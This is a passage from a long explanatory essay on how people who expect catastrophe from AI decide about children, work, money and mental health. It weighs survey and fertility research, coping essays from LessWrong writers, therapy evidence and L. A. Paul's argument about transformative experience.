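Many others haven't changed their plans. One person who had worked at Nate Soares's institute for about four years, and who counted themselves among the most pessimistic forecasters, was having a child that year. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a new father guesses that things have perhaps a 3% or 5% chance of going well, and doubts that his daughter will reach adolescence. He had been writing about how to face doom since 2022, before she was born.

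These accounts show that even a p(doom) above 90% doesn't stop everyone from having children. But they can't be used to estimate how often it stops people, because those who have quietly decided against children may not reply.

### Is a short life unfair to the child?

One opponent of having children compared it to knowingly conceiving a child who will die of cancer at ten. Someone replied that a child with cancer dies before her friends do, whereas extinction would kill everyone at about the same time. This reply is weak because the child loses the same seventy years in both cases. A better reply is that she could not have had a longer life. If her parents wait until the danger has passed, they will have a different child, and she will never exist (philosophers call this the non-identity problem). Her short life wrongs her only if it would have been better for her not to live at all.

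Julia Wise, a mother who expects AI to transform the world but doesn't know whether the change will be good or bad, takes a similar view in *Raising children on the eve of AI*. She thinks most children are having a pretty good time by the age of about one, so another 5, 10 or 20 years would be well worth having. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. But almost any happy child would say the same, and their answer doesn't show that Wise would have wronged anyone by not having children.

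The person who found the prospect distressing also worried that a child's happiness means little without a future. Several parents disagreed, one angrily. They said that children enjoy books and games without thinking about what comes later. This is surely true of toddlers, but less obviously so of teenagers who follow the news.

Others pointed out that for most of history about half of all children died before 15, and people had families anyway. For a child born today to face the same odds from AI, at a constant yearly risk, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years would have to be about 37%. The comparison therefore supports having children even at quite high estimates of AI risk, but not at every estimate. The two risks also differ because parents who lost two children to smallpox might still raise three, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill the whole family.

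All of this assumes that the worst outcome is death. Wise says so and admits that she hasn't thought through dystopia or torture. One father said that two years with his son would have been worthwhile even if the world ended tomorrow, but he made an exception for people who seriously fear futures of extreme suffering. Someone with that fear might decide against having children even if extinction didn't worry them, because a small chance of a terrible life could outweigh a large chance of a good one.

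### The parent's time

Parents who work on reducing the risk have less time for that work, a problem that Dorota, who teaches chemistry, doesn't face. Wise accepts that one person may feel entitled to a family even if her work suffers, and that another may care more about the work than about personal fulfilment. She doubts that parenthood makes people more productive, especially mothers, but she thinks it would be corrosive if people in the field treated childlessness as proof of dedication. Paying for a lot of childcare would recover some of the time. The lost time matters more if timelines are short, since a year away from work is 10% of the next decade but only about 3% of the next thirty years.

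Another argument is about the parent's own happiness. The first one to three years of parenthood can be exhausting, and parents put up with it partly because they expect things to get easier. Someone who thinks disaster is two years away might not want to spend those years pregnant or caring for a baby.

One parent expecting a second child had assumed, before the first was born, that a child wouldn't be worth having if the world ended within a few years. A month after the birth, the parent suddenly and deeply felt that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. This is good evidence that the rewards of parenthood can come early, but not that they do for everyone, since a parent with postnatal depression might have reported the opposite.

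Waiting to have children until the danger has passed may be a reasonable compromise for a 22-year-old. A woman of 35 who waits ten years will probably lose the chance to have a biological child, although freezing her eggs would improve her odds. If AI kills everyone, any child she had would die too. If AI brings rapid medical progress, doctors may be able to extend her fertility. She is most likely to regret waiting if AI progress slows and the world of 2040 looks much like today's, so waiting is riskier for her if she is less confident in short timelines.

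### A parent's dread

Hutchinson's fear for her son shows how much worse the belief can feel to a parent. One person without children expected to feel helpless to protect a baby from a hostile AI, and to have less time to do anything about the risk. These are reasons to expect a more painful life for the parent, but they don't show that the child would suffer. One parent agreed that it is bad to raise a child amid extreme anxiety, but concluded that parents should avoid creating that atmosphere rather than avoid having children. Some people will find this easier than others, and a person who already can't sleep because of the risk has reason to doubt that a baby would help.

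Parents can keep much of their fear from young children. Wise says little to her children about AI, and thinks they worry more about climate change and pandas losing their habitat because they hear more about those problems outside the family. The father who doubts that his daughter will reach adolescence still enjoys his time with her. His wife wrote the girl a letter saying that they may not be able to give her a good world but hope to give her a good childhood.

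Wise has made only modest changes to how she raises her children. They travel more, even when it means missing school, and the family got kittens. These changes would do the children little harm if she is wrong about AI. The children still go to school, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they wouldn't be happier at home. She compares preparing children for today's careers to training a blacksmith in 1750, when factories were coming but still some way off. She also doesn't want to leave her children unprepared for a fairly normal future.

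### Two estimates compared

Suppose two invented people, Ines and Ruth, estimate the risk of human extinction. Ines puts it at 10% within 30 years, and Ruth puts it at 80% within 10. In the table, each has a child today, the yearly chance of extinction is constant over her forecast period, and Ruth expects the danger to be over if humanity survives the decade. The table leaves out all other causes of death.

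| | Ines: 10% within 30 years | Ruth: 80% within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction per year | 0.35% | 14.9% |
| Child reaches age 3 | 99% | 62% |
| Child reaches age 10 | 97% | 20% |
| Child reaches age 18 | 94% | 20% |
| Average years lived before age 3 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Average years lived from 3 to 18 | 14.5 | 4.2 |

Ines's 6% risk of losing her child before 18 is well above the ordinary risk in a rich country, which is about 1% or less. But most people who would have a child at 1% would probably still have one at 6%, and her child can expect nearly all of a normal childhood. If she is 35, waiting five years would avoid only a 1.7% chance of extinction and might leave her unable to have a child.

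Ruth's decision depends much more on her values. Suppose she expects the first three years to be hard and the rest to be good, which gives an average of 4.2 good years and 2.4 hard ones. The good years outweigh the hard ones if she gives both equal weight, but not if a hard year counts twice as much as a good one. For Ines, the good years easily outweigh the hard ones either way. If the danger continued at the same rate after the first decade, Ruth's child would have about a 6% chance of reaching 18.

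Ruth must also decide what she thinks about creating lives. If a happy life is good in itself, even an average of six or seven years counts in favour of having the child. If creating a happy person is neither good nor bad, the decision depends on what Ruth wants and on how the child would affect other people. If parents shouldn't have a child who will probably die young, Ruth shouldn't have one, but Ines may. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to create a person would tell both women not to have children, regardless of the risk from AI.

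### Surveys of people without children

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of expecting extinction from AI on whether people have children. An opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *AI anxiety is undermining families* (2026), blames AI for discouraging people from starting families, but it is about economic insecurity, not extinction. In July 2026, the United Nations Population Fund published a survey of more than 108,000 adults aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories. According to DevelopmentAid's *Young people value partnership and parenthood but barriers block their dreams* (2026), the Fund attributes falling fertility to economic and housing constraints rather than to young people rejecting family life.

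Axios' *Why more U.S. adults are choosing not to have kids* (2024) reports on an earlier American survey by the Pew Research Center. Among childless adults under 50 who said they were unlikely to have children, 38% gave the state of the world, apart from the environment, as a major reason. The "state of the world" could mean AI, war or politics.

The sociologist Philip Cohen reanalysed the data in *Most Americans who aren't having children don't want to* (2026). He reports that 40% gave the environment or the state of the world as a major reason, but only 1.3% gave no other kind of major reason. Among the 40%, 82% also said that they didn't want children, didn't like them or wanted to focus on other things. Cohen concludes that environmental worries have little independent effect. The overlap doesn't quite prove this, since fear about the future could be why some people don't want children,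 but it is a good reason not to assume that everyone who mentions the state of the world would otherwise have had a child.

### Evidence from climate worry

Researchers have studied climate worry much more closely than worry about AI. Interview studies consistently find that people with strong environmental concerns doubt whether to have children, while surveys of representative samples give mixed results, according to the Population Council's *Dimensions of environmental attitudes and general fertility ideals*. Accounts from believers in AI risk resemble the interviews, so they may also overstate the effect on people in general.

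The link also tends to weaken as the questions move from ideals to behaviour. *Climate and the Crib*, a report by the Canadian think tank Cardus, found that women who worried about climate change or overpopulation wanted smaller families in an ideal world. Worry was much more weakly linked to the number of children they intended to have, and it had no significant effect on actual births. Population Europe's *Research shows connection between climate worries and peoples' decisions* describes a link between climate worry and intentions to have fewer children in Finland, Estonia and Sweden. However, *Attitudes towards childbearing, population, and the environment* (Jylhä, Kolk and Fairbrother, 2025) found no clear evidence of an effect on childbearing decisions in Sweden.

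The best studies follow people over time and count births. *Are environmental concerns deterring people from having children?* (Powdthavee, Oswald and Lockwood, 2024) followed 1,972 childless British adults for six years, during which about 24% had a child. People with very green habits, such as taking fewer flights and avoiding excess packaging, had an estimated 19% chance of having a child, compared with 29% for people with the opposite habits. Only a few dozen people had habits that far from the average. Opinions about climate change, including whether a major environmental disaster was coming soon, didn't significantly predict births. If expecting disaster put people off having children, those opinions should have mattered more. People with green habits may instead prefer a different way of life.

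Some of these people may also have been postponing children rather than deciding against having them. *Do Environmentalists Forgo Parenthood?* uses the same British survey but follows about 20,000 people from 2009 to 2022. The gap in parenthood between people with high and low environmentalism scores widened between the ages of 25 and 35, then narrowed by 42. Researchers who followed believers in AI risk for only five years could also mistake a delay for a decision to stay childless.

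*Too worried about the environment to have children?* (Peters, Striessnig and colleagues, 2025) used yearly German data from 1984 to 2020 and found no significant link overall between environmental concern and becoming a parent, though concerned people in the older generations studied were less likely to have children. *Climate change narratives and first births in the UK* (Weychert, Vignoli and colleagues, 2026) found that heavy exposure to climate news was associated with fewer first births, but only among people with strong pro-environmental attitudes. Perceived long-term climate risk did not significantly change this association.

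A Dutch study asked about the future more broadly, which makes it a closer parallel to fear of AI. *Societal Pessimism and the Transition to Parenthood* (Ivanova and Balbo, 2024) followed 1,807 childless adults who had rated whether life would be better or worse for the next generation in areas such as work, relationships and well-being. The more pessimistic they were, the less likely they were to become parents. *Future fears*, a summary of the study, reports that the link remained after the researchers accounted for depression and satisfaction with income. Other differences between optimists and pessimists could still explain it.

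It is unclear how far any of this applies to extinction from AI. Few people who worry about the climate expect everyone to be dead within ten years, so Ruth's belief might have a much larger effect. But some people avoid having children to reduce their carbon emissions, and AI risk provides no comparable reason. Fear of death may even increase the wish for children. *The nexus between environmental concern and future childbearing aspirations* cites a Polish study that linked climate worry to weaker intentions to have children and anxiety about death to stronger ones.

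### Do people do what they say?

The essayist who doesn't expect to have children may change his mind. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) invited researchers to predict which Dutch adults would have a child between 2021 and 2023. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1 using F1, a measure that rewards finding the people who had a child without wrongly including others.

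Stated intentions predict births over the next three years much better than basic demographic facts do. A simple model that used only whether and when people intended to have a child scored 0.64, while one that used age, sex, education, partnership and existing children scored 0.25. The best of 69 models, which could use the whole survey, scored 0.76 but still missed about a third of the people who had a child. Sivak and colleagues estimate that chance in conception and pregnancy would keep even an ideal model below a perfect score, so some of those misses were unavoidable.

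Researchers should take seriously a 34-year-old who says that AI has put her off having a child in the next three years. They have less reason to rely on a 21-year-old who says she will never have children, because she has perhaps twenty years to meet someone, revise her p(doom) or change her mind for reasons unrelated to AI.

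## What advice do believers and therapists give, and does it help?

People who have decided what to do about work, pensions and children may still lie awake thinking about the end of the world. Most of the advice for them comes from other believers, in essays on LessWrong and similar sites. Scammell and DivineMango (2022) collected many of these essays in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* and warned that an approach that is great for one person may be bad for another. Most of the writers accept the reader's estimate of the risk and try to change how the reader lives with it, but they disagree about how to do this.

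### Deciding to stay sane

In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a three-part answer to journalists, who sometimes ask how he is coping with the end of the world. As a fiction writer, he considers a character driven mad by approaching doom a cliché, so he declines to be one. He also tries not to make the end of the world a story about himself, since his feelings matter much less to him than the world does. Finally, he simply decides to stay sane.

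He explains the decision by comparing it to how he sometimes gets out of bed. He imagines himself getting up in a few moments, then lets his body act on the image. He treats the image as a plan, although it feels like a prediction. He thinks people do some foolish things in a crisis because they expected to, so he never tells himself that a breakdown would be the natural response to bad news. He doesn't claim that this works on all suffering. A hand on a hot stove hurts regardless of what the person expects, and someone whose brain produces too little of a neurotransmitter may need medication.

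Yudkowsky doubts that many people can copy him. He published the essay because another LessWrong writer, Raymond Arnold, asked him to. Arnold had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about the risk, and it had helped to hear that he could choose not to be. So the advice has helped at least one person, though his problem was fairly mild. It probably helps Hutchinson less, because her fear for her son isn't melodrama.

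One reader objected that the end of the world is so unlike anything people have prepared for that they may not know what a sane response would be, especially if they had hoped to leave a mark on the world. The reader saw this as more of a danger than behaving crazily. Someone replied with a base plan of staying still and dying quietly, which they said is already better than going crazy and can be replaced as soon as a person thinks of something better. Another reader found this too low a bar, because a sane person also has to take in new information and act sensibly on it.

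The objectors have a point. Ivanov's client Alex, who quit his job and then wondered whether to floss his teeth, needed something to do, and may not have been melodramatic at all.

### Living as if things will be all right

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote *You will be OK* out of concern for young LessWrong readers. He argues that if there is some probability X of doom that you can't affect, you should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X. Americans and Russians grew up with a real chance of nuclear war and still went about their lives. When people do have some control over a danger, he advises taking common-sense precautions, such as wearing a seat belt, and then putting it out of mind.

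Many readers objected to the title. On January 1, 2026, Barak added an explanation that separated a prediction from a working hypothesis. The prediction is that AI will most likely bring a vast improvement in most people's lives. The working hypothesis is that people should live from day to day as if they will be OK. Someone with a p(doom) of 60% has to reject the prediction but could still adopt the hypothesis.

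Whether she should act as if all will be well depends on the decision. Suppose she puts the risk at 60% over the next ten years. She can go on a trip with her sister now, or wait ten years and take a trip they would enjoy twice as much. If she acts as if all will be well, she will wait. But she has only a 40% chance of being alive to go, so the later trip is worth 0.8 times as much as the earlier one, and she should go now. For Dorota, whose 15% risk over thirty years comes to about 5% over ten, the later trip is worth 1.9 times as much, and waiting is clearly better. Barak thinks individuals can spend most of their time not worrying as long as the probability of doom isn't close to 1. That may be good advice about worry at almost any estimate, but it works as a rule for decisions only when the estimate is fairly low.

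Other critics thought Barak had answered the wrong fear. One, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that young people are also reacting to uncertainty about work and money. Experts disagree so widely that a layperson can't simply trust them, and few young people have enough savings to prepare for several futures. Another reader compared Barak to someone on a hill telling villagers on the beach that they will be fine as a tsunami approaches. Barak replied that there is no hill for extinction, and that he was standing on a two-inch mound of sand. He accepted that an established professor of 51 has much less to fear from the job market than a student.

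A reader who used to work with hospice patients noticed that the calmest patients were usually those who had most fully accepted that they would die. This reader worried that reassurance from experts encourages denial. Barak rejected the comparison because he thinks doom is far less likely than a hospice patient's death. Both could be right for people with different estimates of the risk. Assuming the best is reasonable for someone who puts the risk at 5%, but it would leave someone who puts it at 95% unprepared for what she expects.

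### Valuing the attempt

In 2022 Yudkowsky announced, partly in jest, that his institute's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". He thought survival so unlikely that people shouldn't depend on it emotionally, and suggested they aim for something they could achieve.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* argues that people who care deeply about human survival, but think nothing they can do has a decent chance of securing it, often do nothing at all instead of whatever has the best chance of helping. They may lie in bed depressed, or spend a technology company's salary on short-term pleasures. Changing this feature of human psychology would be ideal, but few people manage it. Valuing the attempt itself gives people in this position a reason to act.

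Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, where the odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Raising the chance from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, as does raising it from 50% to 67%. The two changes therefore count as about the same gain in dignity, although the second adds about 17 times as much to the chance of survival. This lets a researcher who thinks the situation is almost hopeless take as much satisfaction in her work as one who thinks survival is as likely as not. If she knows how far each project would move the odds, she will rank her options in the same order by dignity or by the chance of survival, so using dignity affects her motivation without distorting her choices.

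In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish supports the goal behind "die with dignity" but calls the phrase demotivating and depressing. In card games, a losing player's outs are the cards that could still win her the game, and she plays to them by preparing for one to turn up. According to Scammell and DivineMango, Ladish thinks the two slogans describe the same strategy but have different connotations. Dying with dignity makes him picture a peaceful patient who has stopped fighting to survive, while playing to one's outs suggests someone careful and engaged.

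Their collection includes a related suggestion from Duncan Sabien that people define victory as having done their best with what they had. Extinction would still be terrible, but it wouldn't undo that victory. Another writer, TurnTrout, argues that rational choice doesn't require a person with a bleak forecast to be glum.

A person who values the attempt may keep doing work that doesn't help. The forum post *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* gives almost the opposite advice, that someone who has rationally concluded her work is too unlikely to make a difference should treat her misery as a signal and stop. This is better advice for someone who could be doing something more useful. But if she has already picked the best available long shot, her misery isn't a sign that she should stop, and she may do better to take pride in the effort.

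Rodriguez combines the two approaches. She plans her work for the futures in which the problem is real but solvable, and lets herself be sad about the ones she can't affect. This could become wishful thinking if she forgot how unlikely the solvable futures were. Ruby, another writer in the collection, warns that any way of living with a high p(doom) should keep a person in touch with reality, even when it is uncomfortable.

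### Calming the body first

Valentine, a LessWrong writer, thinks many believers should deal with their fear before they try to deal with AI. In *Here's the exit*, which Scammell and DivineMango describe as controversial, he argues that most talk of AI doom on the site is a kind of addiction, in which people use intense thought to avoid emotional pain they feel in their bodies, much as an alcoholic uses drink. He accepts that the risk from AI is real but wants people to "get sober" before they think about it.

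His argument starts from the body's emergency response, which prepares people to act within minutes. If your heart is racing over AI, and nothing you do in the next few minutes will affect your survival, he says you are "living in a mental hallucination". This proves less than he suggests. A mother waiting overnight for her child's biopsy results may have a racing heart although she can do nothing before morning, but she isn't imagining the danger, and her fear doesn't come from some older pain.

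Several readers also objected that Valentine was claiming to know what went on in other people's minds. Some said they had no such experience and still expected AI to wipe out humanity.

Valentine was more cautious in a 2025 essay, *Consider chilling out in 2028*. He suggests that some believers may carry pain from infancy, before they had words for it, and that describing the world as horrifying is their way of crying. When other believers agree that everything is horrifying, the person feels heard but not comforted, and so cries louder. Valentine says he isn't sure this is happening, and admits that if it isn't, believers might find that hard to prove. He proposes that they reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels much as it did in 2025. One reader replied that most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 the most likely period,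 so an uneventful 2028 would be weak evidence against their views.

People can roughly check whether Valentine's account fits them by asking whether their fear follows the evidence. The account fits Dorota fairly well in the year when she lay awake, since her estimate was 3% and she had read nothing new. It fits Hutchinson's acquaintance less well, since their mood fell after AI advanced faster than expected. Neither case shows how large the risk is, because an old wound can draw someone's attention to a real danger.

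Valentine's best evidence is his own experience of being comforted. At a retreat, probably in 2015, he was explaining how humanity ignores its real problems when the facilitator, who didn't follow all of it, told him he seemed upset and offered him a hug. Valentine started crying and felt better, although he had learned nothing about how to reduce the risk.

### Pacing oneself and finding company

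Valentine writes that fear is useful to people trapped in a burning house, but only exhausts them if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades. In an essay in Scammell and DivineMango's collection, Anna Salamon asks when it makes sense to "borrow from the future" by working to exhaustion and neglecting one's own needs. She thinks AI is an emergency, but that most people wouldn't help more by burning out now than by working at a sustainable pace.

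The case for pacing oneself depends on the timeline. Someone who works 80 hours a week for a year and then burns out has put in about 4,000 hours. At 35 hours a week, she would pass that total in her third year and reach 8,750 hours after five. If everything will be decided within twelve months, she gets more done by working the longer hours. But she would have to be confident of that date, and people who overwork to meet a date that then passes may have little energy left for the next one.

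PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, advises local organisers in its guide not to take on more than they can manage. It suggests that they work out how much time they have before choosing a role. Volunteers fit campaigning around jobs and families, so an organiser who promises too much may soon have to drop out.

Respondents to Greenberg's survey gave similar advice when his team asked what they would tell a newcomer. They recommended working at a sustainable pace, acting on early signs such as poor sleep or falling motivation, and keeping friends outside the field. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that on visits to the San Francisco Bay Area he was shocked that people couldn't have a single conversation that wasn't about AI, even at social events.

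Friends who don't share the belief can still offer support. Greenberg suggests telling them how the work feels without arguing about whether AI is dangerous. Chang's relatives were only mildly curious when he explained AI safety at a birthday party, and they might have responded more warmly if he had said that his job frightened him. Rodriguez was less sure, because she thought some of her friends and family would still find her hard to relate to.

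Shorter hours won't help everyone. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* attributes most burnout in the field to a lack of hope rather than overwork. Greenberg's results count somewhat against this, since his respondents reported trouble switching off more than twice as often as hopelessness or depression. But his survey missed people who had already quit, and shorter hours won't restore hope to those who stayed without it.

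### Plans that work whether or not catastrophe comes

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz tells people not to bet their lives on a forecast. He thinks it very likely that human-level AI would destroy everything of value if people built it soon, but he still recommends living a fairly normal life, because a normal future might still come and people who aren't ready for it will worry about that now. Someone who has wrecked her finances over AI will also find it harder to admit that she was wrong about it, because her plans make sense only if the world ends.

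Most of his specific advice follows from this. He thinks people should generally keep saving, have children if they want them, and not leave a job just because AI might one day replace it. They can bring forward a few things they have always wanted to do. He doesn't recommend living only for pleasure, which he expects to feel empty after perhaps a month or a year.

He also advises against large debts, except for a mortgage. A believer might consider borrowing heavily to enjoy the money before the world ends. Suppose a woman spends $50,000 a year and can borrow at 5% interest after inflation. She borrows the same amount every year for ten years and, if the world is still here, repays it over the next twenty. The table assumes that any catastrophe comes at the end of the ten years and that she benefits equally from every doubling of her spending.

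| Extra spending per year for 10 years | Cut in spending per year for the next 20 | Borrowing makes sense if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | about $5,050 | 55% |
| $15,000 | about $15,140 | 64% |
| $25,000 | about $25,230 | 71% |

Each extra dollar she borrows brings her less pleasure than the last and hurts more to repay, so she needs a higher p(doom) to justify a larger debt. If her p(doom) is 60%, she should turn down the two larger loans in the table, even though she thinks she will probably never have to repay them. Mowshowitz makes an exception for people who know a good way to reduce the risk by spending money now.

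He also questions the forecasts. He saw people in his circle act on earlier beliefs that made little sense to him and that he thinks spread largely because people copied one another. He asks readers to consider whether that is happening again.

Justis reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much*. He argues that ideas of doom spread easily and are therefore probably overstated, and that even medium-term forecasts are unreliable. He compares a 2% risk from AI with an American's lifetime risk of dying in a car crash (about 1%), from an opioid overdose (1.5%) or from cancer (14%). People make plans and have children despite those dangers.

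Scammell and DivineMango note that Justis's argument depends on a fairly low estimate, perhaps below 40%. The comparison with cancer is also weaker than the percentages suggest, because most people who die of cancer are old, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill a child and her parents on the same day. Justis may reassure Dorota when she puts the risk at 3%, but a reader who puts it at 60% gets more from Mowshowitz, whose advice doesn't require her to lower her estimate first.

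Even cautious plans can go out of date, though flexibility has held up better than any particular skill. In 2023, Mowshowitz was asked for steps that nobody would regret, and he suggested staying flexible and, on the margin, learning to code. He wrote that if AI wiped out the demand for coding, that would be the least of anyone's worries. About three years later, a reader of *You will be OK* whom people regularly ask for career advice wrote that they wouldn't go into entry-level software. A graduate can now have trouble finding a first programming job without any AI catastrophe, and it may well be her biggest worry.

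### What therapy tries to change

A therapist who uses cognitive behavioural therapy might ask a client to identify the thought behind a worry and consider the evidence for and against it. A client who worries that a friend has stopped liking her because he hasn't answered a text often ends up with a more realistic view and feels better. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that this exercise is really unhelpful for many people who fear AI, because they have already thought hard about the evidence and concluded that the danger is real. Bella's therapist treated her fear as irrational, which only made her more anxious.

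Greenberg wrote a book on self-improvement with a clinical psychologist, though Rodriguez said that neither she nor Greenberg was an expert on the combination of mental health and existential risk. Greenberg's point is convincing for clients who know the arguments well, but others have seen only headlines and haven't weighed the arguments. A client who is certain of doom may have weighed the evidence badly, and Greenberg would call her overconfident. A believer also has thoughts about herself that she can test against evidence, such as that she will miss something vital if she stops checking X, or that a good person would never take a holiday. A therapist can question those thoughts without taking a position on AI.

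Greenberg recommends acceptance for the fear of catastrophe itself, by which he means admitting that it may happen while still working to prevent it. He compares the believer to a patient who will probably die within a year but can improve her chances. Accepting that she may die lets her stop trying to refute the thought and concentrate on surviving, whereas if she denies the danger, she may not do what would help, and the thought will keep coming back.

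In his view, acceptance works by changing what a person compares her situation with. Someone who had $10,000 and lost $3,000 to a scam feels bad whenever she looks at her balance, while someone who had $4,000 and received $3,000 is delighted by the same $7,000. The sooner the first person stops expecting to see $10,000, the sooner she feels better. This may be harder for a believer, because the scam is over, while a believer's estimate of the risk may change again next month.

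Greenberg thinks constant checking of AI news keeps fear going, which is a reason to limit it. He gives the example of a friend who flies regularly but has never become less afraid of it. The friend checks the weather constantly before each flight, and if it looks doubtful he cancels or travels another way. He therefore learns only that flying is safe for people who check the weather obsessively.

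Rodriguez pointed out that flying is safe and AI may not be, but she answered that reading every update doesn't make anyone safer. Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day. He advises people who work on AI to choose a few trusted sources and ignore the rest, so that they don't feel they have to keep watch. He guesses that at least 97% of the time, a stressful article only reminds readers of a danger they already knew about.

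The flying example also shows how treatment for fear of AI has to differ from treatment for an ordinary phobia. As a young man, Greenberg overcame severe social anxiety by approaching strangers, and eventually by asking men he didn't know for a hug. He expected someone to punch him, and nobody did. A believer can't test the fear that AI will kill everyone this way, because another uneventful year proves little. She can still learn that thinking about it for ten minutes doesn't stop her from cooking dinner afterward.

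Some believers resist treatment because they think their fear is proportionate to the danger, or that they need it to keep working. The psychiatrist David Burns asks patients to imagine a magic dial that controls how much of an emotion they feel. Rodriguez was drawn to the idea that constant fear was the correct response, but when Greenberg asked where she would set the dial, she said far down, though not at zero. The question lets a patient seek relief without conceding that the danger is small.

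Therapists treat hopelessness partly by changing what a client does. In behavioural activation, the client lists activities she normally enjoys, predicts how much she will enjoy each one, tries it and then rates how much she enjoyed it. According to Greenberg, people usually enjoy the activities more than they predicted. The method might suit Alex because he could go for a run without first deciding whether anything matters.

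Peer groups try to reduce isolation and shame by showing members that other people react as they do. But if Valentine is right that believers can amplify one another's horror, a group could also make its members feel worse. Much would depend on whether they talked about how they were coping, including how they were sleeping, or compared their AI timelines.

### How good the evidence is

Many randomised trials have found that cognitive behavioural therapy helps people with anxiety disorders. Acceptance and commitment therapy has generally done about as well in trials that compared the two. There is also good evidence that behavioural activation helps people with depression. A believer who can't sleep or work therefore has good reason to see a therapist, whatever her p(doom).

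It is less clear how much someone in milder distress would gain. Patients in these trials usually have a diagnosed disorder. Very few of Greenberg's respondents seemed to have one, so they have less room to improve. Patients with an ordinary phobia also fear something unlikely to hurt them. People with cancer often have realistic fears, so studies of them may be a better guide to fear of AI.

Greenberg's survey offers more direct but much weaker evidence. His team asked respondents which remedies they had tried and which had helped most. Therapy, medication and talking to friends and family stood out as most helpful among the people who had tried them. He gave no percentages, and in such a small survey only a few people may have tried medication.

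People also tend to look for help when they feel worst. Suppose a woman's anxiety score averages 10 and swings between 6 and 14. If she joins a peer group when it reaches 14, her score two months later will probably be closer to 10 even if the group didn't help, and she will sincerely report an improvement of several points. Comparing only participants' own ratings from before and after a programme will therefore overstate its benefits.

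A programme with more applicants than places could correct for this by randomly choosing who starts now and who starts in three months, then comparing the two groups before the second begins. It should also record each person's p(doom). If anxiety fell only among people who lowered their estimates, the programme would have changed their minds about AI rather than helped them live with a high estimate. Recording how much participants worked would show whether calmer people became complacent, as some believers fear.

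The essays rest mostly on their authors' experience. Yudkowsky began refusing to become a dramatic character at about age nine, so even he can't know how he would have turned out otherwise. But readers don't need to wait for a clinical trial to try advice that takes little effort and is easy to reverse. Dorota could read about AI only on Saturdays for four weeks, return to her usual habits for the next four, then repeat the cycle once, writing down each morning how she had slept.

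## Can a person know in advance what the belief would cost?

All this advice is for people who already hold the belief. Dorota's brother Marek, also hypothetical, has two small children and has never examined the arguments. When she offers to lend him her book, he refuses because he thinks he would never sleep properly again. He may be right, but he is predicting how he would react to a belief he has never held.

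### Paul's argument

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks people can't make some predictions of this sort. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, takes the decision to have a first child as her example. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. To choose rationally, a person must estimate the value and probability of each outcome, at least approximately, and pick the act with the highest expected value.
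2. When people decide whether to have a child, the value they mainly consider is what it would be like for them.
3. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of her own before she has one, because no earlier experience is similar enough.
4. She therefore can't assign a value to having a child, and a choice based on imagining it isn't rational.

Paul supports the third premise with a thought experiment from Frank Jackson. Mary, a neuroscientist, has lived in a colourless room since birth and knows every scientific fact about colour. When she first sees something red, she still learns what seeing red is like. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative. Parenthood often changes a person's core preferences too, which makes it personally transformative. A childless woman who tries to judge whether motherhood would suit her is then judging for a future self with different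 values.

The argument also applies to people who decide against having a child because of how they imagine parenthood. If coming to expect a catastrophe is a transformative experience, Marek can't rationally refuse the book because he imagines sleepless nights, nor could Dorota rationally choose to read it because she imagined herself coping. Paul makes an exception for cases where other values outweigh the personal ones. Someone who thinks she might help prevent extinction may have good reason to read on, however it would feel.

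### Whether expecting a catastrophe is transformative

The third premise fits this belief less well than it fits parenthood. Marek has been afraid before, and he has probably waited for a worrying medical result, so comparisons like the glass bridge that Hutchinson's friend described can help him in a way they couldn't help Mary. *Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul, argues that similarities to past experiences give people partial knowledge of a new one, and that this is often sufficient to estimate how desirable they would find it.

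The comparisons can still mislead him, because he might not feel the risk until some time after he comes to believe in it, as happened with one of Hutchinson's friends.

It is also unclear how often the belief changes what people value. Alice Blair left MIT, and Ivanov's client Alex lost interest in his job. But a mother who fears for her son already wanted him to grow up before she heard of AI, so her plans may change a great deal while her values stay the same. Dorota, whose estimate is 15%, changed neither her plans nor her values. The belief is probably transformative in Paul's full sense for a minority, and Marek can't rule out being one of them.

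Marek can, however, approach the belief gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* says that love can change people little by little, although smiling at a new acquaintance or having coffee with them changes nobody. Marek could read one chapter, see how he sleeps and then decide whether to read another. Nobody can try parenthood that way. The main drawback is that he might stop after the most frightening chapter and never reach the objections.

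### Asking people who have been through it

Marek could also find out what happened to others instead of trying to imagine the belief. If 100 people like him had examined the arguments and 10 had slept badly for more than a month, he could estimate his own chance of the same at about 10% without knowing what it was like for them.

Paul (2019) answers this question in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* with an example in which Dracula offers to make you a vampire. His minions assure you that the choice is easy, but they are already vampires and judge the life by a vampire's preferences. You are still human, and you have to decide whether those preferences should count.

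This is a real difficulty when believers say that the belief has given them a purpose. Rodriguez finds incredible meaning in work on existential risk, but Marek may not want to become a person who finds meaning there. The difficulty is much smaller for sleeplessness, which is what worries Marek, because he would consider a sleepless night bad both now and after adopting the belief. He could therefore answer his question about sleep from other people's outcomes, if anyone had recorded them. He can't answer it from the surveys of AI safety workers, because nobody questioned the respondents before they came to the belief.

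### How well people predict their own feelings

*Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* tests Paul's view against data. It compares how accurately people predicted their feelings about transformative and ordinary experiences, and finds no systematic difference. Marek may therefore predict how the belief would make him feel about as well as he would predict his feelings after losing a job, which people often get wrong.

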